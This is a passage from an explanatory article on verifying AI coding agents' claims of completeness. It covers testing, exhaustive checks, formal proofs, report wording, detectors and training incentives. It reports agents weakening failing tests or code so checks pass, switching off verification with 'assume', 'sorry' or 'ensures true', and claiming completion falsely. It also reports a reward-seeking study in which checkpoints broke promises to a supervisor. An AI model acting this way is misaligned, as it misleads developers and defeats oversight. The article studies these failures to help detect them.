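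Naziri and colleagues went beyond Python libraries, using the prompt from Maaz and colleagues to have Opus 5 test ten programs, including PostgreSQL, the compilers GCC and Clang, and the remote login tool OpenSSH. The researchers read and reproduced each bug before reporting it. Of their 180 reports, 44 duplicated bugs that other people had reported after the model's training data ended, so the agent couldn't have remembered them. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the other 136, rejected three and hadn't yet decided on 68.

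Only 24 of the 180 bugs were crashes, uncaught errors or hangs. In the rest, the program kept running and gave a wrong result, which a tool that looks only for crashes would miss. For example, a text-replacement function in the database ArangoDB returned null instead of an empty string when given an empty string to search in. The agent found this by comparing the function with Python's `replace`.

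The rejection rate is low largely because of the screening. In a separate experiment with the same agent and model, the researchers sampled 30 distinct test failures, and only nine were real bugs. The sample is small, but it suggests that when a test like this fails, the test is wrong more often than the program. An agent checking its own work can therefore plausibly justify weakening any test that fails, so a developer should ask to see the inputs the agent excluded.

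### When the same agent writes the code and the properties

In most of these studies, the agent tested software that other people had written. An agent that reports on its own work may have written both the code and the tests, and both may be based on the same mistake.

Suppose that, under a specification, an invoice gets a late fee after 30 days, and an agent wrongly includes day 30. It writes `days >= 30` in the code, then writes the property that every invoice at least 30 days late has a fee. Hypothesis is likely to try exactly 30, and the test will pass. Testing more inputs won't reveal the error, because the property contains the same mistake as the code.

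*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a second agent helps only if it doesn't inherit the first one's misreading of the specification. It can pick up that misreading from the first agent's code, tests or explanation. Two agents running on the same model may also misread the specification in the same way, even without contact.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much the code influences the tests. They collected faulty solutions to programming tasks from five smaller or older models and had the models write tests. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no difference. Both figures are low partly because the researchers kept the hardest fault they had for each task.

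An agent can revise its code repeatedly and still leave errors that its own tests miss. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes tests and then improves its code until they pass. In most of the agent's failures, the final code passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's hidden ones.

These two studies used ordinary tests with specific expected results. He et al. argue that properties should be more reliable, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. For instance, checking that a list is in order takes less skill than writing a fast sorting function. On 100 competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-32B solved 63% but verified solutions with 87% accuracy. On the hard problems, the figures were 32% and 76%. Discarding any property that contradicted the worked examples supplied with a problem raised overall verification accuracy to 93%.

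This is good evidence that properties can catch errors of reasoning, but weaker evidence that they can catch misread requirements, because competition problems state their rules carefully and come with examples. The worked examples would catch the late-fee mistake only if one of them covered a delay of exactly 30 days.

### Properties from the specification

One remedy is to take the properties from the program's specification before the agent reads the code. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, tested how much this matters on 30 buggy drafts of small Python functions. A model wrote the tests without seeing the code.

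| What the test author received | Buggy drafts detected |
|---|---|
| a short task description and an instruction to test edge cases | 18 of 30 |
| the same description and an instruction to write property-based tests | 28 of 30 |
| the description and a list of the specification's rules | 30 of 30 |
| the same list without the rules on invalid inputs | 6 of 30 |

Property-based tests came close to a full list of rules, but two of the 15 sets also rejected correct code. Both insisted that the Roman numeral IIII must cause an error, although the specification allowed it. The drop to six shows how far tests drawn from a list depend on the list being complete. (The researchers wrote both the rules and the final standard of correctness for these functions, which favours the list, but they found a similar gap on code from existing libraries.)

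Models can also misread a specification they are given. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write sets of tests from a specification alone, then ran the tests on a correct implementation written by a human. The implementation passed only 30% to 56% of the sets, depending on the model. The sets rejected between 13% and 84% of the wrong implementations, though for most models this figure comes from only a few repositories. If such a test fails, that is a reason to reread the specification before changing any code.

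Writing down the rules that code should follow can help an agent find bugs, even without an official document. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026) compared two agents on 90 past bugs from Google's production software. One wrote tests directly, and the other first listed what each function requires and guarantees. Over five runs, the second agent detected 63.2% of the bugs, 9.8 percentage points more than the first. When its list included the behaviour that a bug violated, its tests caught the bug 54.9% of the time, compared with 19.4% otherwise. But the agents worked from the corrected code, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent can infer the right rules from code that contains the bug.

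Shukla and colleagues tested the approach on 25 whole applications that coding agents had built from written product requirements. In one method, an agent wrote properties from the requirements before opening the code. In the other, it saw only the code. Together the methods found 169 candidate bugs: 70 with both methods, 56 only with the requirements and 43 only with the code. A language model judged which failures were real bugs, and the researchers agreed with it on all 25 failures they checked by hand.

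Starting from the code tended to be better for finding bugs caused by malformed input, such as a shopping cart that crashed on an invalid quantity, while starting from the requirements was better for finding violations of rules about what users do. In an imitation of GitHub, for example, if two people saved changes at the same moment, the application would accept both but lose one.

The source of a property can matter even when both methods find the bug, as happened with a chat application. The requirements allowed a member with the right permission to remove anyone of equal or lower rank. The server followed this rule, but other code hid the "kick" button when the two members had equal rank. The test based on the code checked only that the server and the button agreed. It correctly failed, but the agent then proposed changing the server to match the button, which would have made the test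 pass even though the application violated the requirements.

The overlap also suggests that the two methods together missed some bugs. They found 126 and 113 bugs, with 70 in common, so capture-recapture estimates a total of about 203, which is 34 more than the 169 they found together. This estimate is rough because the two searches weren't independent.

### Comparison with a reference implementation

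Sometimes another program already does the job correctly. The property to test is then that both programs give the same result for every input, so nobody has to work out what the result should be. This suits agents that rewrite existing software in a new language.

In *Ephyra*, Keles (2026) used this method on three such rewrites. Agents wrote the generators, ran the comparisons and investigated the differences, with about eight hours and a $100 budget for each program.

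| Rewritten program | Reference | Bugs found | Cost of the agents | Share of code run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uutils coreutils, basic file and text commands | GNU coreutils | 30 | $87 | 33.4% |
| brush, a command shell | bash | 17 | $67 | 35.7% |
| gitoxide, a version-control tool | git | 14 | $45 | 27.3% |

A reference protects against a shared misunderstanding only if it is independent. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, an agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the manual for cronie, a job scheduler, and tested the program against it. The comparison exposed a real bug, in which a job meant for alternate days starting on Sunday also appeared on a Monday. But if the agent had misread the manual in the same way as cronie's developers, its model would have matched the program's behavior.

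Even an independent reference supplies only the expected results, so the tests still need a source of inputs. Keles tuned the input generators with measurements such as code coverage and input variety, and found that agents sometimes improved a measurement without making the tests better at finding bugs. In all three rewrites, about two-thirds of the code never ran. The agents had good evidence for each difference they found, but very little evidence that the new program behaves like the old one on every input.

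## Exhaustive enumeration and proof

The property-based test of `parse_date` and `format_date` drew 100 dates, but the years 2000 to 9999 contain only 2,921,940. Random generation is meant for domains too big to try in full, and a loop can try all of these dates, probably in under a minute. If every date comes back unchanged, that settles the claim for those two functions over that range.

The table shows how long it would take to test every value in some other domains at a billion tests per second, a speed that only a simple compiled function is likely to reach.

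| Domain | Number of inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| every date from 2000 to 9999 | 2.9 million | 3 milliseconds |
| every 32-bit number | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| every ten-character text made of digits and slashes | 26 billion | 26 seconds |
| every pair of 32-bit numbers | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| every ten-character text made of letters, digits and common symbols | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 1,900 years |

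Testing every 32-bit number takes seconds and is certain to find even a single bad value, such as 1,803,442,917, which random sampling would almost certainly miss.

In *There's Only Four Billion Floats—So Test Them All!* (2014), the programmer Bruce Dawson recommended exhaustive testing for 32-bit floating-point numbers, a format that many programs use for fractions. A blog post had presented fast rounding functions as correct, but its `ceil` function, which rounds up to a whole number, gave wrong answers for many inputs, including 1. Testing all four billion bit patterns took about 90 seconds. One of the corrected versions still mishandled NaN, the special value for "not a number".

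An exhaustive test needs the right answer for every input, usually from a reference implementation. It also assumes that the result depends only on the input. If a function keeps state from its last call or reads a setting, its domain includes that state or setting as well as its arguments.

Exhaustive testing is sometimes possible even for an operation with two inputs. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 1995) traces a division fault in Intel's Pentium processor to five entries missing from a table on the chip. The fault affected one in 40 billion random single-precision divisions, so a billion random tests would have had only about a 2.5% chance of finding it. But multiplying either number by two doesn't change the relative error, so a tester can ignore the exponents and try only the 2²³ × 2²³ pairs of leading digits. Those 70 trillion divisions take about 20 hours, compared with 585 years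 for all pairs of inputs. This shortcut depends on another universal claim, that the chip handles exponents separately and correctly, which somebody has to establish from the design.

### Every combination of a few settings

Combinations of settings multiply as quickly as inputs do. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, and 40 have more than a trillion. Combinatorial testing instead covers every combination of a few settings at a time.

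*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a set of 13 tests that covers every combination of values for any three of ten on/off settings. There are 120 ways to choose three settings and eight ways to set them, which makes 960 combinations. Each test fixes all ten settings and so covers 120 of the 960, which is why so few tests are enough.

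If all 13 tests pass, and the tests would detect a failure, then no combination of three settings is enough by itself to cause a failure. The same tests can't show this for four settings, because any four have 16 combinations and 13 tests leave at least three of them untried.

The method therefore assumes that failures depend on few settings. The guide describes code that fails only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300, which any test combining those two conditions would expose. In a NASA database application, a single value triggered 67% of the failures. Combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and combinations of up to three for 98%. In the other software that NIST examined, the figure reached 100% with combinations of four to six values. NIST (2016) reported that nobody had found a failure involving more than six parameters. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust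 and Assurance* calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but adds "(within reason!)" and says they may not find every defect.

Much of this evidence is limited to failures that somebody noticed. A failure that needs seven particular settings at once would rarely occur in use or testing, so it would rarely appear in the data.

*Test them all, is it worth it?* (2017) tests every configuration of JHipster, a tool that generates web applications according to a developer's choice of database, login method and other options. Of the 26,256 configurations, 9,376 (36%) failed, and six faults explained nearly all of these failures. Five of the faults involved two settings and one involved four.

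| How the configurations were chosen | Number tested | Faults found, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| the JHipster team's own selection | 12 | 0 |
| to cover every pair of settings | 41 | 5 |
| at random | 41 | 4.5 on average |
| to cover every triple | 126 | 6 |
| at random | 126 | 5.3 on average |

The tests of every triple found the four-way fault partly by luck. Random selection did nearly as well for the number of tests it used, so the main advantage of combinatorial testing here is that testers can say exactly which combinations they have tried.

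Hand-picked test cases can hide a high failure rate, as the team's own result shows. With 36% of configurations failing, 12 chosen at random would all pass only about 0.5% of the time. The team's 12 did all pass, but the team had been testing those same 12 after every change for several weeks and had presumably fixed whatever broke. An agent that tests only the default configuration may see no failures for the same reason.

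Even this study's claim to have tested "all" configurations has limits. JHipster allowed 162,508 configurations, but the researchers tested 26,256 after excluding some kinds, such as those that used Oracle's database. The tests ran an average of only 45% of the Java lines in each application, so a configuration that passed could still have bugs. The study took eight person-months of work and 4,376 hours of computing.

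### Small structures and short runs

Lists and trees can be any size, but a tester can set a size limit and try every structure up to that limit. *Korat*, by Boyapati, Khurshid and Marinov, introduced a tool that generates every distinct valid structure up to a chosen size. For example, there are 15 search trees with at most three nodes and values from 1 to 3. Trying to remove each of the three values from each tree gives 45 tests.

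In *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, Marinov, Andoni and colleagues planted more than 200 small faults in each of ten programs that use data structures. Testing every structure up to a size of five to seven detected more than 90% of the faults in eight programs and just under 90% in the other two. In those two, the missed faults that the researchers inspected seemed to have no effect on the program's behaviour. The researchers also compared testing all structures up to one size with testing an equally large random selection that included bigger structures. The random tests detected fewer faults in five programs, more in two and the same number in three.

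The size limit can determine whether tests expose a fault. In one planted fault, a loop that should have moved from node to node kept returning to the same one. On trees with up to four nodes, the loop never ran more than once, so the fault had no effect and tests missed it despite achieving full coverage. With five nodes, the loop could run forever.

Daniel Jackson, who created the software-modelling language Alloy, called the underlying assumption the small scope hypothesis. According to *Larger scope to make sure?*, a discussion among Alloy users, the hypothesis is that for many models, a property that can fail at all can fail in a small case. The planted faults are good evidence for this, at least for mistakes such as using the wrong variable.

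TimSort, the sorting method in Java's standard library, is a counterexample. It divides a list into stretches that are already in order and records their lengths in a small array. While trying to prove the code correct, de Gouw, Rot and colleagues (2015) discovered that this array could overflow and crash the program, as they report in *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken*. OpenJDK's bug report, *TimSort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException on worst case long arrays*, includes a test that reproduces the crash with a list of 67,108,864 elements. Developers had already tried to fix the bug by enlarging the array, but the 40 entries it had for the longest lists were still too few.

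Trying every list of up to ten elements would not have found that crash. The small scope hypothesis is least reliable when code contains a fixed capacity or a threshold, and an agent can look for those before it chooses a size limit.

Bounded model checking limits the length of a run instead. The tool replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, say ten, and translates the program and the desired property into one logical formula. A solver then looks for inputs that violate the property. If there are none, the property holds for every input, as long as the run stays within ten passes of each loop. Because the solver works on the formula instead of trying inputs one by one, it can sometimes check every pair of 32-bit inputs in seconds.

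Checking runs only up to a limit assumes that a fault would show up in a short run. A limit of one pass would miss the error in the faulty search-tree loop, but a limit of two would catch it. If an account locks after five wrong passwords, a limit of four attempts would miss every bug in the locking code. Some tools can also check that no run needs more passes than the limit, and if that check succeeds, the result covers every run without the assumption.

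Software whose parts run at the same time is harder to check exhaustively. Model checkers are good at finding timing errors that occur only in rare circumstances, as Jackson (2019) notes in *Alloy*, but the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of parts. Three parts with ten states each have 1,000 combined states, and ten such parts have ten billion.

### One argument for every input

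A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, with no limit on their size. For example, insertion sort starts with an empty list and inserts one number at a time in the right place. The empty list is in order. If inserting a number into any ordered list always gives another ordered list, then the list is in order after every step, however many numbers there are. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because the proof has to work for only one program.

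In a machine-checked proof, software checks every step of the argument. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of tool. Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, which works with Rust, pass most of the reasoning to an automatic solver. In Lean, whoever writes the proof builds it from smaller steps.

The program still has to prove the right thing. Here is a complete Dafny method with a specification for sorting:

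```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. It requires that, in every pair of numbers in the result `b`, the earlier one is no larger than the later one. Dafny accepts the method even though the method ignores its input and always returns an empty list. An empty list has no pairs, so the claim about every pair is true, just as it was true that all callers of the nonexistent `parseDate` were up to date.

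One more line closes the gap:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

Now the result must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, so Dafny rejects the empty list. The two lines together allow only one correct answer for whole numbers, but for invoices sorted by date they would leave open the order of two invoices with the same date.

When an agent reports that code is "formally verified", it has proved a particular theorem about the tool's model of the code, provided the tools work correctly.

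The theorem may cover less than the developer expects. A specification can include preconditions, which limit it to certain inputs. If an agent has verified `parse_date` only for text in the form `31/12/2026`, the proof doesn't cover what happens when unverified code passes in something else. De Gouw and colleagues proved that a corrected version of TimSort doesn't have the crash they found, which is narrower than proving TimSort correct. According to CWI, the Dutch research institute where de Gouw worked, the proof still took more than two million inference steps.

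The model can also be simpler than the real program. Dafny's `int` has no maximum, so a proof about it doesn't show that a version using 32-bit numbers is safe from overflow. Verus does account for the limits of machine numbers. Most proofs also leave out running time and the possibility of running out of memory.

A proof about a program is reliable in practice only if tools such as the verifier, the compiler and the processor work correctly. Even with a flawless proof, a program that divides numbers could give wrong answers on a faulty Pentium.

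An agent can also switch the checking off. In Dafny and Verus, `assume` makes the tool accept a statement without proof, and in Lean `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. A developer should search the code for both before accepting a claim that it is "verified". The developer should also check whether the agent changed the specification, since replacing a hard requirement with `ensures true` makes the proof trivial.

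### Language models that write verified code

To measure how well models can do this work, Bursuc and colleagues gave nine of them formal specifications, most for a single function, and asked for code with a proof. Each model had five attempts on most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after a failure. The researchers blocked the tricks described above.

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
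|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The researchers then read some of the successful solutions. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language or from a description in English. In nearly a quarter of the successes, then, the checker had accepted a correct proof of something other than what the task's creators intended. When a Dafny specification was weak enough to allow a trivial solution, the models gave one. (The researchers read only five solutions for each language and source of tasks, so these percentages are rough.)

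A specification that is too weak is more worrying than a failure to find a proof, because every tool still reports success. When a model can't find a proof, the checker reports an error and the developer knows that the claim remains open.

Models improved quickly at the easier task of adding the missing hints Dafny needs to verify an existing program. On the benchmark DafnyBench, the best model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025, and at least one model solved about 96% of the tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cautions that DafnyBench doesn't fully test whether a model can repair a faulty specification or build proofs within a large repository.

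Starting from plain English is harder because the model also has to write the specification. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) asked several models to write verified Dafny programs from only a description of the problem. Five, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, produced no verified solutions, while Gemma 4-31B, a smaller model from Google, produced some. The models that failed are well behind the best available, so this is weak evidence about what a leading agent can do.

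### What still stops ordinary claims

The 2025 scores are also a poor guide to what AI can prove now. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If a model can help prove that, the difficulty of proofs is probably no longer the main reason agents don't prove they have handled all edge cases.

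A bigger reason is that nobody has written down what there is to prove. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state, and mathematicians agree on the statement. A reader who trusts Lean can check those lines without reading millions of lines of proof. The billing package has no such statement. To write one, somebody would have to define which dates are valid, what a late fee applies to, and which of two possible moments a repeated local time refers to.

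An agent can draft these definitions, but if it misreads when a late fee starts, its proof can be valid even though the program charges the fee on the wrong day.

Ordinary software also depends on things outside itself. The billing package reads a database, receives messages from a payment company, runs on Python and uses libraries that other people wrote. A proof needs a mathematical description of each of these, and it applies to the real system only if the descriptions are accurate. If the payment company starts sending a new status, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the real system.

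Requirements also change. If the company decides to allow 45 days instead of 30, the specification has to change, and the agent has to prove the code correct again. Having AI write the proofs should make this much less of a burden than it used to be. It helps less with the other two problems, since a person still has to decide what the software should do and find out how the outside systems behave.

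For now, the best candidates for exhaustive checking or proof are small parts of a program whose rules somebody can state in full, such as date arithmetic or the rules for who may delete an invoice. An agent can try every input if there are few enough and write a proof if there aren't. The developer then has to read the specification instead of the code. The specification is usually shorter, but not always easier to read. A developer who can't read Dafny may ask the agent to explain the specification in English, but that explanation could also be wrong.

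## Wording and rewarding claims of completeness

Most claims in an agent's report will never be proved, but the agent can still word them so that a developer can check them. For example, if an agent's search finds 14 calls and misses a fifteenth, the agent can accurately report "I updated the 14 calls my search found", whereas "I updated all callers" would be false.

### Rewriting a bare "all"

A reader can check a claim of completeness if it gives the domain, the method used to list the members, the number found, the exclusions and the version of the code. The table shows rewrites of three claims from the invented billing report.

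| Bare claim | Claim a reader can check |
|---|---|
| "updated all callers of `parse_date`" | "All 14 references found by the language server at commit `3f9c2e1` are up to date: 11 calls now pass a time zone, and three imports needed no change. I did not search for calls through reflection or in other repositories." |
| "fixed every occurrence of the hard-coded UTC offset" | "`git grep` for `-05:00`, `-18000` and `hours=-5` found 23 lines before my edits and none at commit `3f9c2e1`. I did not search files that Git ignores or look for other ways of writing the offset." |
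| "handled all edge cases" | "The specification names six unusual conditions for dates. Five have tests, which pass at commit `3f9c2e1`. The sixth, a local time that occurs twice, has no test." |

The count would expose an empty search. The commit lets the reader repeat the search on the same code and see whether the agent edited anything afterwards. If the agent checked only a random sample, the claim should also give the sample's size and the error rate the sample can't rule out.

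An agent can list the kinds of call its method misses, even though it doesn't know the individual calls, because the kinds are much the same every time. But a developer who sees "reflection not searched" under every report will soon stop reading it. If a quick check, such as a search for `getattr`, can remove an exclusion, the agent should run it instead of adding another caveat.

Yang and colleagues similarly advise stating which version a claim concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and whatever remains unverified. For the plugin that hung after passing a test with a stand-in, they suggest keeping the 19-millisecond result in the report, mentioning the stand-in and adding "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." They haven't tested whether such wording changes what developers decide, and a developer in a hurry may still read "all 14 references" as "all callers".

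### Records that account for every item

To write such a claim, an agent has to track individual items while it works. *StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that adds this kind of record to Claude Code. When the agent changes a function's parameters or deletes a source file, the software searches the repository for callers, tests and documentation that the edit may affect. Before finishing, the agent should change each relevant item or record why it needs no change.

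In the paper's constructed example, an agent adds a required encoding argument to a function called `load_config`. The agent searches and finds a service and a command-line program that call the function, a test, and an example in the README file. It updates the service and notes that it still has to inspect the command-line program. Newer notes then push this note out of the short summary the agent normally sees. When the agent keeps rereading the same file, a separate session reviews the full log and brings the forgotten command-line program back to the agent's attention.

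The written reasons also help a reviewer. If the agent writes "no change needed, this test has its own loader", the reviewer can disagree, which they couldn't do if the report never mentioned the test.

Zou and colleagues tested StateHarness with Claude Sonnet 5 on a benchmark of multi-file refactoring tasks. The share of checks passed rose from 82.7% to 94.4% for imports and from 90.9% to 100% for documentation. It stayed at 93.3% for call sites, which is disappointing because the record seems best suited to callers. StateHarness also includes reminders and other features, so the gains may not come from the record. The researchers scored the code, not the agent's reports, so the results don't show whether the reports became more accurate.

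The rule about a change or a reason is only an instruction, and nothing enforces it. In one task, the agent recorded that its compression results missed both targets, then stopped without trying to fix them. A report based on that record would at least have been honest about the missed targets.

In *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a system for operating desktop programs, the agent can propose that its work is done, but only a separate verifier can mark a requirement as met. One task was to fill 21 spreadsheet cells with the host cities of three AI conferences for each year from 2013 to 2019. The agent claimed to have finished with eight cells filled. The verifier rejected the claim, and the agent continued until all 21 had a city. An agent without this check left many cells blank and pasted a search query into one of them.

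That domain is unusually easy to audit because the request specifies the 21 cells. The verifier was much less reliable across 354 runs of varied tasks with Qwen3.5-27B. It recognised 81% of the successful runs, compared with 67% for a verifier that saw only screenshots. However, a calculation from its published scores suggests that about 28% of the runs it accepted had failed.

A record of successful actions isn't enough either. *RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents that control robots and found that 82.1% of Claude Code's failed runs and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim of completion. In another comparison, telling the agent which actions had failed lowered the share only from 87.5% to 81.2%.

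### How agents come to believe they have finished

Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, use the term "illusory completion" for when an agent treats a task as solved while some requirement is unmet or unchecked. They studied search agents, which look for an answer that satisfies several conditions. For each condition, an evaluator model records whether the search results satisfy it, refute it or leave it unknown, and separately records whether the agent affirms it, denies it or hasn't addressed it.

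Comparing the entries exposes four patterns of failure. The last column adds an invented equivalent for a coding agent.

| Pattern | What the search agent does | The same mistake with callers |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | affirms a condition without evidence | says the tests have no old calls, without searching them |
| Overlooked refutation | misses evidence against a condition | ignores a search result that shows an old call |
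| Stagnation | repeats searches that add nothing, then stops with a condition unchecked | runs the same `grep` three times and gives up on reflection |
| Premature exit | stops without ever addressing a condition | forgets that the request included the nightly scripts |

An answer can be correct and still count as "underverified" if the agent never found support for one of the conditions. Similarly, a claim about "all callers" that turns out to be true may have been a lucky guess, which would give little reason to trust the agent's next claim.

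Ko and colleagues then showed agents the status of each condition while they worked. In the best cases, this reduced underverified answers by 26.5% and improved accuracy by 11.6%. *Polished but Unresolved* (2026) found smaller gains on travel planning with Qwen3-14B, an older and fairly small model. Having the model list each requirement's status and plan its next steps raised its score from 19.0 to 21.4 out of 100. Giving the same prompt at one random moment lowered the score to 18.4, so timing seems to matter.

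Even a perfect record doesn't guarantee an accurate report, because a language model usually writes the final message. The system in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) accepts an operation as complete only if the verifier cites evidence and automatic checks pass, and it treats an invalid verdict as "unknown". The paper notes that the reply written from these records may still misrepresent them. A simple precaution is to have a program, not the model, copy the counts and open items into the report.

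### What a detector can learn from the transcript

Another option is to check the report after the agent has written it. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector for this, using GPT-6 Astra. It receives the report and the earlier transcript, but not the user's later complaints. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the records, and returns a verdict with evidence and reasons. Its instructions are based on the kinds of error the researchers had found in disputed reports.

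For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They tested both methods on 409 real reports.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of alarms that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

(F1 combines precision and recall in one number. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for unfaithful claims and the F1 for faithful ones.)

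In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the list loaded more entries only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector flagged the false claim, but the simple request didn't. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that `npm install` had generated a lock file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim, since the file had been absent before and the command normally creates it.

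The scores exclude claims that the annotators couldn't resolve, so they are weak evidence of how well detectors handle the hardest cases. Any detector that reads only the transcript also has a basic limit, whatever its score. Suppose an agent's search finds 14 calls to a function, the agent updates them, and it reports that all callers are up to date. Those may be the only calls in one project, while another project has a fifteenth that the search misses because it builds the function's name at runtime. The two transcripts can be identical, so no detector can tell from them which report is true. A detector can correctly flag that "all callers" goes beyond "the 14 calls found", but it would have to flag this in both projects.

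A checker that inspects the work itself can do better. In *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an evaluator opened files and queried system state, then recorded requirements as satisfied, violated or unresolved. Agents passed 37.0% of a set of office workflow tasks with this inspection and 34.3% without it. On banking tasks, they passed 49.5% with it and 46.0% without. These gains in task success are modest, and the study didn't measure the accuracy of reports. An evaluator that inspects code also needs its own way of listing the callers, and that method will have its own blind spots.

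### Why training may produce overclaims

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One proposed explanation for overclaiming is that some graders rely on the model's own report. If a grader can't check whether the work is complete, a confident false report scores as high as a true one.

Some evidence suggests that graders make this mistake. Advani, in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service sessions and found that language-model judges systematically miss "false success", where an agent claims to have done something but the system's state shows it didn't. Yang and colleagues cite a model trained to predict the output of tools, which learned to add assurances of success that raised its scores from a judge without making its predictions more accurate. They also cite an experiment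 in which persuasive text with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons, so some judges are less easily swayed than others.

A second explanation applies even when the grader is careful. Suppose the grader runs tests that cover only 12 of a function's 15 call sites. An agent that updates only those 12 gets the same reward as one that updates all 15, for less work. Training then rewards "apparent success". Smyth and colleagues take this term from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's 2026 account of agents overselling incomplete work.

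Training tasks may also fail to distinguish honest reporting from a habit of claiming completeness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right, which had worked in training, instead of collecting the coin it was supposed to reach. If most training tasks are small enough for one search to find everything, an agent earns the same reward for following the rule "write 'all done' at the end" as for following "write 'all done' when everything is done". The two rules lead to different reports only on larger tasks, and by then the agent may have learned to write "all done" whether or not it has finished.

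Højmark and colleagues tested the related idea that training teaches models to do whatever they think the grader rewards. They took checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave the models a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

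| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards completion" | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards honesty" |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Beliefs about the grader came to matter much more, at least in this task, and the researchers found a similar upward trend on average across 14 coding evaluations. The experiment suggests that if a model learns that its graders favour claims of completion, later training may make it more likely to make them. It doesn't show that real graders reward false reports, or that the released o3 behaves like these checkpoints.

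OpenAI has tried to train against this. Its 2025 system card for GPT-5, the successor to o3, describes giving the model partly or wholly impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The later GPT-5.6 models still rarely admitted their gaps on feasible tasks, the file reviews in the study by Smyth and colleagues. Learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it skipped part of a possible one, though the published results can't confirm this.

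### A simple scoring rule

Suppose a grader has a hidden list of all 15 calls to `parse_date`. The agent searched for the calls and found 14. It updated 13 and left the other unchanged because it was in an old export script that the agent couldn't test. The agent never saw the fifteenth call, which builds the function's name at runtime.

The grader gives each claim in the report 1 point if the evidence supports it, −3 if the evidence refutes it and 0 if it stays unresolved. For an agent choosing between a bare "all" and saying nothing, the size of the penalty sets how sure it should be. If the claim has a chance p of being true, and the grader can always settle it, making the claim pays on average when

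p − 3(1 − p) > 0, so p > 3/4

A penalty of 19 would raise the threshold to 95%.

The unresolved verdict serves the same purpose as "unknown" in the study of Joern's call graphs, and *ClaimReceipt* (2026) has an "inconclusive" verdict for auditing evaluations of agents. Treating unresolved claims as false would punish agents for records that nobody kept, while treating them as true would reward claims that nobody can check. A score of zero is a reasonable compromise, but it gives an agent that has made a false claim a reason to hide the evidence, because hiding it raises the score from −3 to 0. A grader can reduce this incentive by capturing the full output of every command itself.

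Here is how the rule scores six ways of reporting the same work:

| What the report contains about callers | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "All callers now pass a time zone." | refuted | −3 |
| "The language server found 14 calls. 13 now pass a time zone; the one in `export.py` does not. I did not search for calls through reflection." | supported | 1 |
| "I went through the callers." | supported | 1 |
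| nothing | no claim | 0 |
| "All callers in `invoice.py` now pass a time zone." (There are two.) | supported | 1 |
| "The callers are probably fine, though some may need changes." | unresolved | 0 |

The rule penalizes the false "all", as intended, but the informative report scores no higher than one that uses a vague verb or an absurdly narrow domain. An agent loses no points for saying nothing or hedging every claim. It could also split the informative report into 13 sentences, one for each updated call, and earn 13 points.

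### Making the rule harder to game

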